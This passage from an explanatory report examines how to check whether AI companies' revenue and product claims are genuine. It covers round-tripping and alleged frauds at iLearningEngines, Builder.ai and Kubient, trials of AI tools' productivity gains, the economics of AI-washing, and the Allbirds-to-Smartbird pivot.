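After ten circuits, Ledgerleaf has reported almost $9 million of revenue, and its cash has fallen to about $817,000. It will show a small loss if it records its payments to Partner as running costs, but if it records them as the purchase of a lasting asset, such as a dataset, it can spread the cost over several years and show a large profit now.

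An investigator should begin with cash, using statements that come directly from the bank. She needs to see outgoing payments as well as incoming ones, because nearly $9 million really did arrive and the incoming payments alone would look fine. Next, she can compare the company's customers with its suppliers, including their owners, directors and addresses. An overlap isn't proof of fraud, since startups often buy from each other, and a bank might both lend to Ledgerleaf and use its software. But when the sums in each direction are large and similar, she should ask for evidence that both sides received something for their money.

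She should also call customers, using phone numbers she has found herself, and ask who uses the product, what they pay, and whether the seller has ever paid them. Large unpaid invoices are another warning sign, because a company that invents sales without circulating any cash will accumulate invoices that nobody pays. If a company has $10 million of annual revenue and $5 million of unpaid invoices, customers are taking about six months to pay on average, though there may be an innocent reason, such as a slow-paying government department. A low figure doesn't rule out round-tripping, since the money the seller sent out comes back to pay the invoices.

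Round-tripping is not specific to AI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Executives Of Data Intelligence And Mobile Advertising Companies Charged* describes an alleged round-tripping scheme between the data seller Near Intelligence and the advertising company MobileFuse. Law360's *Data Co. Founder's $25M Fraud Trial Set For January* reports that Near's founder faces trial in January 2027 on charges that he conspired to inflate revenue by $25 million, though he was discussing a plea.

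### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Money also moves in a circle when a chip or cloud company invests in an AI developer that buys its products. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and distribute its models (Morningstar, *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*), and Anthropic buys computing from both. If a cloud company invests $1 billion in a developer that spends the same amount on the cloud company's computing, the cloud company gets its money back and reports it as revenue.

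These circular deals differ from round-tripping in that the companies disclose them, the developer gives up shares, and the supplier delivers computing that the developer uses. The money also counts as the supplier's revenue, not the developer's. The developer's revenue comes from whoever pays to use its models, so these deals are little evidence of whether its sales are real.

Defenders see the deals as ordinary financing, since a developer needs computing power before it can sell anything, and a supplier that understands the business is a sensible investor. Their case is strongest when the developer earns enough from outside customers to pay the supplier. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was well above its compute costs.

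Critics reply that a supplier's sales look more secure than they are when the supplier helps fund them. The newsletter writer Les Barclays, in *How AI Startups Hallucinate Their Revenue Metrics*, says the profits are circular too, because cloud companies fund Anthropic, its valuation rises, and they record the gain on their Anthropic shares as income. He calls this "nothing improper, but entirely non-cash".

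The critics' concern is more serious for suppliers whose customers could not pay without the suppliers' money. If such a customer ran out of money, the supplier would lose both the sales and the value of its shares in the customer. Something similar happened around 2001, when many young phone companies failed after buying telecoms equipment with loans from its makers.

### iLearningEngines

iLearningEngines, an American company that described its product as an AI platform for workplace training and education, joined the stock market in April 2024. It reported $421 million of revenue for 2023, and its market value peaked at about $1.5 billion. That August, the short seller Hindenburg Research accused it of inventing most of its sales. Hindenburg had bet on a fall in the share price, so it stood to gain from being believed, but much of its evidence came from public records.

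Hindenburg Research's *iLearningEngines* focuses on a company that iLearningEngines identified only as its "Technology Partner". In 2023 this partner collected $389.4 million on behalf of iLearningEngines, 92.6% of iLearningEngines' revenue, and charged iLearningEngines $388.2 million for services. The companies offset these amounts, leaving $1.2 million. In March 2024, just before it went public, iLearningEngines had only $800,000 in cash.

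Hindenburg explained how this arrangement would help a fraudster. Invented sales bring in no money, so unpaid invoices pile up. Those sales also cost nothing to deliver, so gross margin looks implausibly high. Invented costs cancel the invoices and lower the margin to a believable level. iLearningEngines reported a gross margin of 69% for the second quarter of 2024, which would be unremarkable for a software company.

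The SEC had asked iLearningEngines in 2023 whether the partner was a related party, meaning one with close ties to the company or its managers, and iLearningEngines said it was not. Hindenburg identified the partner as Experion, a company based in Dubai, and found an old version of a related company's website that listed iLearningEngines' chief executive as its American contact. Hindenburg also found a customer that supposedly paid $50.3 million a year for the platform while iLearningEngines paid that customer about $30 million a year for data.

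Some of Hindenburg's other evidence was weaker. iLearningEngines said it earned $138 million from India in 2022, while its only Indian subsidiary reported about $850,000 for the year to March 2023. The gap is large, but a company can sell to Indian customers through a subsidiary elsewhere.

The share price fell by more than half after the report. Investors sued within weeks (Rosen Law Firm, *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws*, 2024). The company filed for bankruptcy in December and went into liquidation in March 2025, according to Carrier Management.

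In March 2026, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026), which represented the former chief executive, Harish Chidambaran, announced that a federal court had dismissed an investors' suit with prejudice, so the investors could not bring the same claims again. The court found that they had not adequately alleged false statements, intent to deceive, or losses caused by the statements. Three weeks later, prosecutors unsealed a criminal indictment of Chidambaran and the former finance chief, Farhan Naqvi, which seems to conflict with the dismissal.

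According to Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), prosecutors allege that at least 90% of the 2023 revenue was fabricated. They allege that many of the customers were shell companies controlled by employees, friends or relatives, and that money from investors and lenders went to supposed customers and came back as sales. After Hindenburg's report, the defendants allegedly sent a lender a false confirmation of a contract, so a document from a supposed customer would have done little to verify the revenue.

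The indictment also alleges, according to CFO Dive, that a prospective investor looked for a customer that was supposed to pay $50 million a year, found "no trace" of it and called this a red flag. The defendants allegedly responded by creating information about the customer to show to investors.

Neither the dismissal nor the indictment establishes whether the sales were real. Investors in American securities cases usually have to set out detailed evidence of fraud before they can demand a company's internal documents, whereas prosecutors can obtain documents while they are still investigating. The charges, however, remain allegations. Debevoise's lawyers note that they concern conventional accounting fraud rather than the company's AI, so evidence that the AI worked well would not show that the sales were real.

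### Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, built apps from customers' descriptions. It became insolvent in 2025 after lenders seized its remaining funds. The *Financial Times* reported that provisional accounts lowered its revenue figures by about three-quarters for both 2023 and 2024. The 2023 figure fell from $180 million to about $45 million, and the 2024 figure fell from an earlier estimate of $220 million to about $55 million.

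Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Faked Deals With VerSe to Inflate Sales, Sources Say* (2025) offers a possible explanation for some of the gap. According to documents and people with direct knowledge, Builder.ai and VerSe Innovation, an Indian social-media company, routinely billed each other for roughly the same amounts between 2021 and 2024. The sources said Builder.ai did this to inflate its sales. VerSe denied the allegation. Two companies can have honest reasons to buy from each other, but matching bills over several years would be an odd coincidence. Records of what each company delivered would help show whether the sales were real.

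News outlets around the world falsely reported that Builder.ai's AI was really 700 engineers in India. The software writer Gergely Orosz repeated the story, then interviewed former employees and published a correction in The Pragmatic Engineer, *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*. The *Financial Times* traced the claim to a social-media post by a cryptocurrency enthusiast with no record as a reporter.

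Orosz found that about 15 engineers had built a working code generator as part of Natasha, a set of AI tools. It used rented GPT and Claude models to plan a task, write tests and then write code that had to pass them. The engineers chose the best models by testing new ones on their own benchmarks. Orosz pointed out that people posing as the AI would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to answer, and that by 2024 a company had no reason to hire them because a rented model could write much better code. His sources had their reputations to protect, but they gave specific technical details, and the company had shown the generator in videos in April 2024.

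The story about 700 engineers probably came from a misunderstanding of how Builder.ai built apps for its customers, which was with 500 to 1,000 developers from outsourcing companies in several countries. Former engineers told Orosz that people inside the company disagreed about whether its main product was Natasha or this development service. Builder.ai had real AI, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of even the revised $55 million depended on it. Customers who were paying for a finished app might have stayed even if the developers had written all the code without AI.

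### Kubient

At Kubient, an American advertising-technology company, both the sales and the evidence for the AI were invented. Its main product, KAI, was supposed to detect when advertisements were being viewed by software instead of people. When Kubient sold shares to the public, it told investors that KAI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged, according to Quinn Emanuel's summary, that the company had analysed "no actual data".

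Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty to charges over what prosecutors called an accounting fraud scheme, and a court sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. The SEC also accused him of lying to Kubient's auditors. An investor with access to Kubient's records could have asked which advertiser supplied the data for the 300% result, then asked that advertiser what it sent, what it received and how much it paid.

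## Whether customers gain from the product

A real customer can pay every invoice without getting anything useful from the product. Its managers may have a budget for trying out AI and no duty to show a return yet. They may fear that competitors are getting ahead, or senior executives may have told them to use AI. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), the e-commerce company Shopify told every employee to use AI, and a manager who wanted to hire someone first had to explain why software couldn't do the work instead. A team under that rule has a reason to buy AI tools even if they don't help much. Peck (2026) reported in *AI's anti-change agents* that businesses are spending billions of dollars to give workers access to AI, but that most haven't yet worked out what to do after that, according to executives.

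Use also spreads from colleague to colleague. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who could try Copilot CLI, a coding agent from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. When more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager already used it, an engineer's odds of trying it in a given week were about three times as high as when none did. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's direct manager used it. The engineers may have copied colleagues because the tool worked, or similar people may end up in the same teams, so a fast-growing number of users is weak evidence that the users benefit.

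Some companies measure how much their employees use AI, which can encourage waste. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a report that employees at Meta used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that the top user on the company's dashboard averaged 281 billion. At $5 per million tokens, that user's tokens would cost about $1.4 million. The seller earns the same revenue whether the tokens produced something valuable or only moved an employee up the ranking.

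### What the customer has to gain

This kind of revenue can disappear once someone compares the bill with the results. It lasts only if the customer gains more from the product than the price plus the cost of checking and correcting its output.

This time Ledgerleaf is the buyer. It gets 10,000 support questions a month, and its staff answer them at a cost of $4 each, including any follow-up. It then buys an AI support tool whose seller charges $1 for each case the tool resolves. The seller counts a case as resolved if the customer doesn't write back within a day. In the first month the tool resolves 6,000 cases by that definition and passes the other 4,000 to staff. The seller says it has saved Ledgerleaf $3 on each of the 6,000 cases, or $18,000.

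But 1,500 of those customers come back later in the week with the same problem. Helping each one takes $5 of staff time, because staff first have to undo a wrong answer. Staff also spend $2,000 of their time checking a sample of the tool's replies.

| Monthly cost | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that go straight to staff | $40,000 | $16,000 |
| The tool's fee | $0 | $6,000 |
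| Cases that come back | included above | $7,500 |
| Checking | $0 | $2,000 |
| Total | $40,000 | $31,500 |

Ledgerleaf saves $8,500, less than half what the seller claimed. It would still save money at any price up to about $2.40 per case. If more than 3,200 customers came back instead of 1,500, it would lose money at the current price.

Even the $8,500 assumes that Ledgerleaf can use the time its staff save. If it keeps everyone on the payroll and has no other work for them, it still pays $40,000 in wages and now pays the $6,000 fee as well.

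The example is realistic in including 4,000 cases passed to staff. In the survey of more than 300 software executives for ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), almost half of companies said their AI agents still needed a person to step in on at least 30% of tasks.

### Payment by outcome

A customer that pays per user pays the same whether or not the tool works. One that pays per token may pay more when the tool works badly. One company in the ICONIQ survey budgeted ten cents for each run of an automated task, but the cost passed $1.50 as its agents retried and corrected their work. If the customer pays by outcome, the seller absorbs that cost and earns nothing when the task fails. A seller that accepts those terms probably has some confidence in its product, and its revenue at least measures something close to what customers want.

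Only a minority of companies still charge by outcome. ICONIQ found that the share doing so rose from 18% to 23% in six months, while the share charging by usage rose from 35% to 42%. Subscriptions remained the most common pricing model.

Whether customers gain depends largely on who defines the outcome. Ledgerleaf's seller counts a customer's silence as success, although she may have given up. The seller could earn more by making it hard to reach a person, by splitting one problem into two cases, or by shortening the waiting period from a day to an hour. It could also collect a dollar each time the tool answers a question that a free help page would have answered.

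Data from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, show how much the definition can matter. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report that 38% of its support chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days. In their trial, an AI assistant for support staff improved customers' ratings but had no measurable effect on repeat contacts. The assistant's seller would therefore have earned a bonus if paid for good ratings, but nothing if paid for fewer repeat contacts. Customers also rated only about 15% of chats, so payment by rating would have ignored the rest.

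A careful buyer would count outcomes from its own records, wait at least a week before paying, and refuse to pay for cases that come back. The last condition alone would save Ledgerleaf $1,500 a month. Ledgerleaf could also send a random tenth of cases straight to staff to learn how many customers come back when no AI is involved.

### Which evidence to trust

Sellers offer many kinds of evidence that customers gain. From roughly the weakest to the strongest, they are:

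| Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Testimonials | The seller picks the happiest customers, and may have given them a discount |
| Usage counts | Staff may use a tool because somebody is counting, or need five attempts to get one good answer |
| Executives' surveys | Executives are often guessing, and some of them approved the purchase |
| Before-and-after comparisons | Demand, staffing or prices may have changed at the same time |
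| Controlled experiments | The trial may measure speed when the buyer cares about money, or test an old model |
| Renewals at full price | Switching may be so much trouble that customers stay with a poor product |

The order of the last two is debatable. An experiment can show that a tool saves time, but not that the time saved was worth the price. A renewal at full price shows that the customer thought the tool was worth it, though they may not have measured anything. Both together are far more convincing than either alone.

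Customers may also drop a product for reasons other than its usefulness. According to Murphy-Hill and colleagues, Microsoft told most of its engineers in spring 2026 that it would end their licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and directed them to Copilot CLI. Microsoft owns the maker of Copilot CLI, so it had a reason to switch regardless of how useful Claude Code was.

Heavy use of a product doesn't establish that customers gain from it. According to *Vibe Coding*, Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. That percentage doesn't show how much more the engineers finish, or whether Google earns more as a result.

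Workers' own estimates have a similar problem. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, the median answer was that AI tools made people three times as fast, but that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated their gains.

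### The report behind "95% of pilots fail"

In August 2025, Fortune reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing (Estrada, 2025). The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that develops technology for AI agents. The figure spread quickly and contributed to a fall in technology shares.

Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, re-examined the survey's figures. Of the organisations surveyed, 60% had looked into custom AI tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully put one to use. Most of the 95% that supposedly failed had therefore never run a pilot. About a quarter of the organisations that ran one succeeded.

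The study also set a strict definition of success. A tool had to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, within six months according to Wiblin. Kevin Werbach, quoted in Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), pointed out that a tool could fall short of this and still bring some return. He could find no clear support for the 95% figure in the document.

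The sample was small, too. Fortune reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but according to Wiblin the report describes 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. He thinks the 5% came from the interviews alone, which would make it two or three companies. If it was three out of 52, the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 16%. All four authors were developing or working on AI agents, which the report recommended as the remedy.

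Wiblin overcorrects when he says that the real finding is roughly the opposite of the headline. If 20% of 52 organisations ran pilots, his success rate of a quarter is based on about ten companies and is at least as uncertain as the 5% figure. He concedes that the study is too weak to settle anything. *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* likewise warns against concluding that most projects succeed just because the report doesn't show that they fail.

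The pilots used models from 2024 or earlier, so even a sound version of the study would be a poor guide to what companies can buy now. Wiblin says the pilots stalled mainly because organisations were unwilling to adopt new tools. That may still be true, and a seller whose customer won't adopt its tool loses the renewal even if the tool works.

### Trials with support staff

Much better evidence comes from customer support, where companies already record how long each case takes and whether it ended well. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a large American software company. An assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, suggested replies that the agents could send, edit or ignore. Agents got access at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because the seller's two trainers could handle only small groups. The researchers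 compared each agent's results before and after getting the tool with those of agents who didn't have it at the time.

Support agents resolved about 2 cases per hour without the assistant and 15% more with it. The least skilled and least experienced agents improved by around 30%, while the best gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. Customer satisfaction hardly changed. Managers chose who got the tool first, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, but a randomised pilot with about 50 workers gave similar results.

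If an agent costs $20 an hour, a 15% gain is worth about $3 an hour, so the tool pays for itself if it costs less than that. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that during software outages, when the suggestions disappeared, agents who had used them still worked faster than before they had the tool, because they had learned from it. A customer that cancels would therefore keep part of the gain, which is good for the customer but awkward for the seller.

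Alibaba's gains were much smaller. In early 2024 the company randomly gave about half of 5,940 fairly new agents an assistant based on its Qwen models. Ni and colleagues found that access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1%, or about five seconds, over four weeks. Agents used its suggestions in fewer than 30% of chats, but the researchers estimate that using them in every chat would have cut the time by only about 4%. Among the fifth of agents with the best previous ratings, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem. These agents took longer to reply when they used the assistant, perhaps because it disrupted how they handled several chats at once. Two of the researchers worked for Alibaba.

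The difference between 15% and 1% is probably due more to the work than to the models. The software company's agents spent about 40 minutes on each technical problem, most of it on diagnosis, so there was a lot of time to save. Alibaba's chats lasted under eight minutes and dealt with refunds and late parcels. A seller that quotes the 15% to a company with short, simple cases is overpromising.

Both studies tested assistants that advised a person. Today's models can handle many cases alone. Using them that way could save far more labour, but it would remove the person who caught the mistakes.

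### Trials with programmers

The evidence on programmers is more contradictory, partly because the tools have changed so fast. A randomised trial of GitHub Copilot covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm, at a time when the tool mainly suggested the next lines of code. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the trial found an average gain of 26%, concentrated among junior developers.

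In METR's early 2025 trial, by contrast, AI slowed experts down. Sixteen experienced programmers listed tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the programmers believed AI had made them faster.

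That result is out of date, as METR has said. It began a new trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code were already widely used, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero.

METR believes the true gains were larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline to take part.

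If programmers refuse $50 an hour to work without a tool, that is fairly good evidence that they value it. They could still be wrong about how much time it saves, as the programmers in the first trial were.

The Microsoft study gives the best recent figures on output at a large customer. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared early users of Claude Code and Copilot CLI with a forecast of their output without the tools, based on their own past work and on colleagues who used neither tool. From January to April 2026, the users completed 24% more pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for review) than forecast, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain didn't clearly fade over the four months.

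This was not a randomised trial, and people who adopted the tools early may have been about to complete more pull requests that spring anyway. The researchers found no effect when they reran the analysis as if the tools had arrived in October 2025, which is reassuring. But all three worked for Microsoft, which sells such tools. They also acknowledge that the number of completed pull requests doesn't measure the value delivered, and that counting them rewards people who split their work into small pieces.

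### When the accounts show no change

Company-wide surveys seem to show smaller gains from AI than most of the recent trials. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Sixty-nine percent of the firms were using AI, but nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

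The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Most of those three years came before capable agents, and many people still used AI very little. The executives averaged 1.5 hours of use a week. If a worker on a 40-hour week does in 1.5 hours what used to take 3, she saves less than 4% of her time. If she spends half of the saved time on extra work the company can sell, output rises by about 2%. An executive could easily miss a change that small among the usual ups and downs in sales, and the company still has to pay for the tool.

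Customers can also save time without earning more or spending less. Programmers who write more code may have to wait for colleagues to review it. A company that wants to use the saved hours to reduce its wage bill has to cut jobs or leave vacancies unfilled. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence of near-term job losses from AI across the economy, though clerical work was declining. Competition can also keep a real gain from showing up in profits. If every bookkeeping firm uses AI to halve its costs and then halves its prices, none of them becomes more profitable, but a firm that gave up its AI tools would soon struggle to compete.

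Part of the delay comes from firms not knowing where AI is useful. *Mapping AI into Production* describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, in which researchers told some of them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI.

Some gains do appear in a customer's accounts, as purchases it no longer makes. In August 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reported that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. Companies that buy coding tools gain from this at the expense of companies that sell simpler software, including some that sell it as AI.

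A technology can be in visible use for years before it produces measurable results. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was everywhere "but in the productivity statistics", and American productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s. Factories that adopted AI early show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Their productivity fell at first while they bought equipment and reorganised, but those that got through this period had stronger growth later.

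A seller can use this history to excuse almost any disappointing result, so the kind of product matters. A general assistant for every employee may take years to show up in a customer's profits, because the customer has to reorganise its work first. A tool for one measurable job should show results much sooner. At the American software company, support agents were resolving more cases per hour in the first month. If Ledgerleaf's cost per support case hasn't moved after two or three quarters, the most likely explanation is that the tool doesn't save Ledgerleaf money, and the seller should not count on a renewal.

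## Why exaggerated AI claims pay, and how researchers measure them

Ledgerleaf can find out within two or three quarters whether its support tool saves money. Investors usually have to decide much sooner, and few ever see the logs, computing bills and trial results that would show what a company's AI does. As long as investors can't check, a company can gain by calling itself an AI company whether or not it is one.

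### A market where buyers can't judge quality

The economist George Akerlof explained the problem in 1970 using second-hand cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so buyers offer an average price for all of them. Because that price is more than a lemon is worth but less than a sound car is worth, owners of sound cars tend to keep them, and the cars left on the market get worse.

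Suppose 100 companies call themselves AI companies. Sixty are genuine and worth 100 each. The other forty have only changed their label and are worth 20 each. An investor who knows these proportions but can't tell the companies apart will pay the average:

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68

The label earns each rebranded company 48 and costs each genuine one 32. Together, the forty rebranded companies gain the 1,920 that the sixty genuine ones lose. Investors break even if they judge the proportions correctly. If they believed that 90% of the companies were genuine, they would pay 92 for each and lose an average of 24 per company.

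If another 100 companies copy the label, only 30% of those using it are genuine and the price falls to 44. Rebranding still earns each copier 24, so none has a reason to stop. Genuine companies may also refuse to sell shares at 68 and instead grow more slowly on customer revenue. If half of them did so in the original example, the price would fall to about 54.

Punishment has to be severe to change this. If regulators catch 5% of rebranded companies, and those companies keep the 48 they gained, the penalty must exceed 48/0.05, or 960, to make rebranding unprofitable. That is about fourteen times what investors paid for the company, which could never afford it. If regulators caught half of the rebranded companies, a penalty of just over 96 would be enough. Prison can deter a founder whose company could not pay such a fine. The next section covers actual penalties.

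The managers who choose the label may also gain from it long before anybody finds out, particularly if their pay depends on this year's share price. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) cites research by Anand and colleagues showing that companies inflate their AI claims most just before they issue new shares, when a higher share price brings in the most cash.

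### Cheap claims and signals that are costly to fake

In 1973 another economist, Michael Spence, worked out that a good seller can prove its quality only if the proof would cost a bad seller more than a good one. Suppose investors pay 100 for companies that pass some test and 20 for the rest, so that passing is worth 80. If a genuine company can pass for 10 but a rebranded one would have to spend 90 to fake the result, only genuine companies will take the test, and investors can trust it. Each genuine company ends up with 90 instead of 68.

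Proof can also be too expensive. If passing the test cost a genuine company 40, it would end up with 60, less than it got when investors couldn't tell the companies apart. It would still have to take the test, because investors would value it at 20 if it refused.

Any company can easily write "AI-powered" on its website, so investors should learn almost nothing from the label. One of Elsayed's examples of AI washing is an AI ethics pledge from a company with no policy, board or audits to support it. Detailed technical descriptions used to be somewhat better evidence, because writing them took technical knowledge. Wen and Guo argue that generative AI has made them much easier to write, so a company can now produce a sophisticated account of its technology whether or not the technology exists.

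Payment by outcome is harder to fake, because a company with a bad model would earn very little. A company whose model works risks little by letting an investor rerun old invoices without the clerks, but the test would be ruinous if the model didn't work. Hiring data scientists falls somewhere in between. It is expensive, but Nate allegedly did it while people placed virtually all of its orders.

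### New names and higher share prices

Changing a company's name is cheap, so it is a good test of whether investors will pay for a label. In 2001, the researchers Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau published a study of companies that had switched to internet-style names, such as those ending in ".com", in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares rose about 74 percentage points more than expected. The rise was similar whether or not a company did much business on the internet.

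The researchers found no sign that the gains faded afterwards. But the companies changed their names before internet shares crashed in 2000, so this doesn't show that the higher prices were right. A new name can also give investors real information if the company is about to change its business. If that explained the gains, companies already working on the internet should have gained less than companies that were just starting, but they did not.

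The pattern returned with later technologies. In *AIbirds Was Sitting Right There*, Dellinger (2026) recalls an iced tea company whose share price rose almost 400% after it added "Blockchain" to its name.

### Allbirds becomes Smartbird

Allbirds, an American maker of wool sneakers, went public in 2021 at a valuation of $4.1 billion. By 14 April 2026 it was worth about $21 million and had agreed to sell its shoe business. The next day it announced that it would rent out GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models, under the name NewBird AI. Its market value rose to $148 million that day. Constantin (2026) reports in *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* that the share price rose 582% and lost most of that gain within weeks.

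The new business existed but was very small. According to Smartbird's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for April to June, the company bought about $2.8 million of servers in April and leased them to a single American customer for three years. The one-day rise in its market value, $127 million, was about 46 times the cost of the servers.

The company's revenue and direct costs for the quarter were both $2.76 million, so its gross profit was zero. Accounting rules treat this kind of lease as a sale, so the company booked the value of the servers as revenue at the start. Annualising that quarter's revenue would give a run rate of $11 million, but the contract brings in about $1 million a year. The company's overheads that quarter were $10.7 million.

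The higher share price helped the company raise much more money, even though most of the rise didn't last. From late April to the end of June, it sold 2.59 million new shares for $15.4 million after costs, or about $5.96 each. The day before the announcement, its market value was about $2.40 a share. At that price, the same number of shares would have raised only about $6 million. The company had earlier warned of substantial doubt about whether it could stay in business. It later reported that this doubt no longer existed, and credited the sale of the shoe business, new loans, the share sales, cost cuts and its AI strategy.

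The sale of the shoe business closed on 9 June, and on 17 June the company announced its new name, Smartbird. Its shares rose more than 50% that morning before falling back. The new chief executive, Nadia Carlsten, had run the centre in Denmark that launched the country's first AI supercomputer. Dellinger reports that she predicted people would forget the shoes in a few months.

Investors had provided only $8.25 million of Smartbird's $100 million financing and could choose whether to provide the other $91.75 million. The quarterly report also shows that the company had signed its first customer in April. Constantin wrote at the time that Smartbird had doubled its financing to $100 million and had no customers, so both statements need correcting.

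Allbirds is a poor example of AI washing, though it is often cited as one. The company did sell its shoe business and buy AI servers, and in its quarterly report it calls the new business "highly speculative, uncertain, unproven" and warns that the share price may not reflect what the business is worth. Smartbird leases out computers, so it has no machine-learning core, and its revenue depends on machine learning only through its customer's need for those computers. The case is better evidence about investors, some of whom paid seven times the previous day's share price on the basis of a plan.

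One company is weak evidence about investors in general, however. Allbirds was tiny by then, and the public could trade only about six million of its ordinary shares, so a fairly small surge in buying could raise the price a lot.

### Who spreads the claims

Founders have the most obvious motive to exaggerate, since they are selling the shares. Investors who already own shares have much the same motive, because they gain when other people believe the claim. Even investors who doubt the claim may buy if they expect to sell to someone more enthusiastic later, so the share price can rise on a claim that many buyers don't believe.

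Journalists gain readers from exaggerated claims about AI. When Zachary Lipton wrote for a data-science website, articles about deep learning (machine learning with large neural networks) drew around ten times as many readers as other stories. In *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*, published in Approximately Correct in 2017, Lipton, then a doctoral student in machine learning, complained that people were widely interested in AI but ignorant of it, and that too few journalists understood it well enough to report it faithfully. He wrote that "charlatans" had filled the gap, and that widely shared lists of AI "influencers" consisted mostly of people who had made no discernible contribution to the field.

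Lipton's evidence was his own experience, and he accepted that much of the attention was warranted. AI has since advanced much further than most people expected in 2017, so some of the excitement he objected to was justified. His point about incentives still holds, because a writer gets the same number of clicks whether or not the claim is true.

Critics can spread exaggerated claims too. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, used "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the sellers' account of a technology but calls it harmful instead of beneficial. Suppose Ledgerleaf announces that its AI has made bookkeepers unnecessary, and a critic writes that this AI will put a million bookkeepers out of work. If clerks are typing in the invoices, both statements are wrong. The critic has also helped Ledgerleaf, because readers tend to trust a claim more when it comes from an opponent.

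Vinsel's argument applies only to critics who haven't checked the company's claims. If Ledgerleaf's model reads invoices as well as a clerk, a warning about bookkeepers' jobs is a reasonable forecast. Debunkers can be careless too. The false story about Builder.ai's 700 engineers probably spread because it made readers who already thought AI was fake feel they were right.

Sociologists who study expectations, such as Harro van Lente, have described how a promise can change what people do before the technology exists. A company announces what its technology will do, and funders set money aside for it. Competitors then announce similar plans to avoid looking left behind. Eventually, a company without an AI plan has to explain why it has none, and the original promise has become a requirement. This can happen without anyone checking the promise, because each party is responding sensibly to what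 the others are doing.

The same research suggests one defence of hype: new technology needs money before anyone can prove that it works. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, draw on work by the economists Miao and Wang to argue that a share price raised by a technology story can act as collateral, helping a company borrow money it couldn't otherwise get. A company short of funds may then have sound economic reasons for talking itself up. Anthropic is a recent example of optimism that paid off, as investors backed it while sceptics doubted that such a business could work.

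That is a good defence of ambitious forecasts but a poor one of false statements about what a product does today. In the example with 100 companies, every rebranded company takes money that investors would otherwise have given to a genuine one, so false claims make it harder to fund the technology that might later work.

### Comparing what companies say with what they invest

MMC Ventures reviewed startups one at a time. To measure exaggeration across thousands of companies, most recent studies instead compare how much a company talks about AI with how much it appears to invest in it. China has many companies to study this way. The number of companies on its main stock markets that mentioned AI in their quarterly communications grew by more than 380% between the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and the second quarter of 2025.

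*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* covers about 2,300 of these companies from 2018 to mid-2025, or 45,128 company-quarters (one company in one quarter). Wen and Guo left out banks and software companies because they wanted to study companies whose main business was not already AI.

Their measure of talk starts with how often a company uses any of 142 AI terms in its reports and investor presentations. A model that can read images then compares the charts with the text beside them and gives an exaggeration score between 0 and 1. A chart with specific test results scores close to 0, and a stock picture next to grand claims scores close to 1. The formula is:

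talk = frequency of AI terms × (1 + exaggeration)

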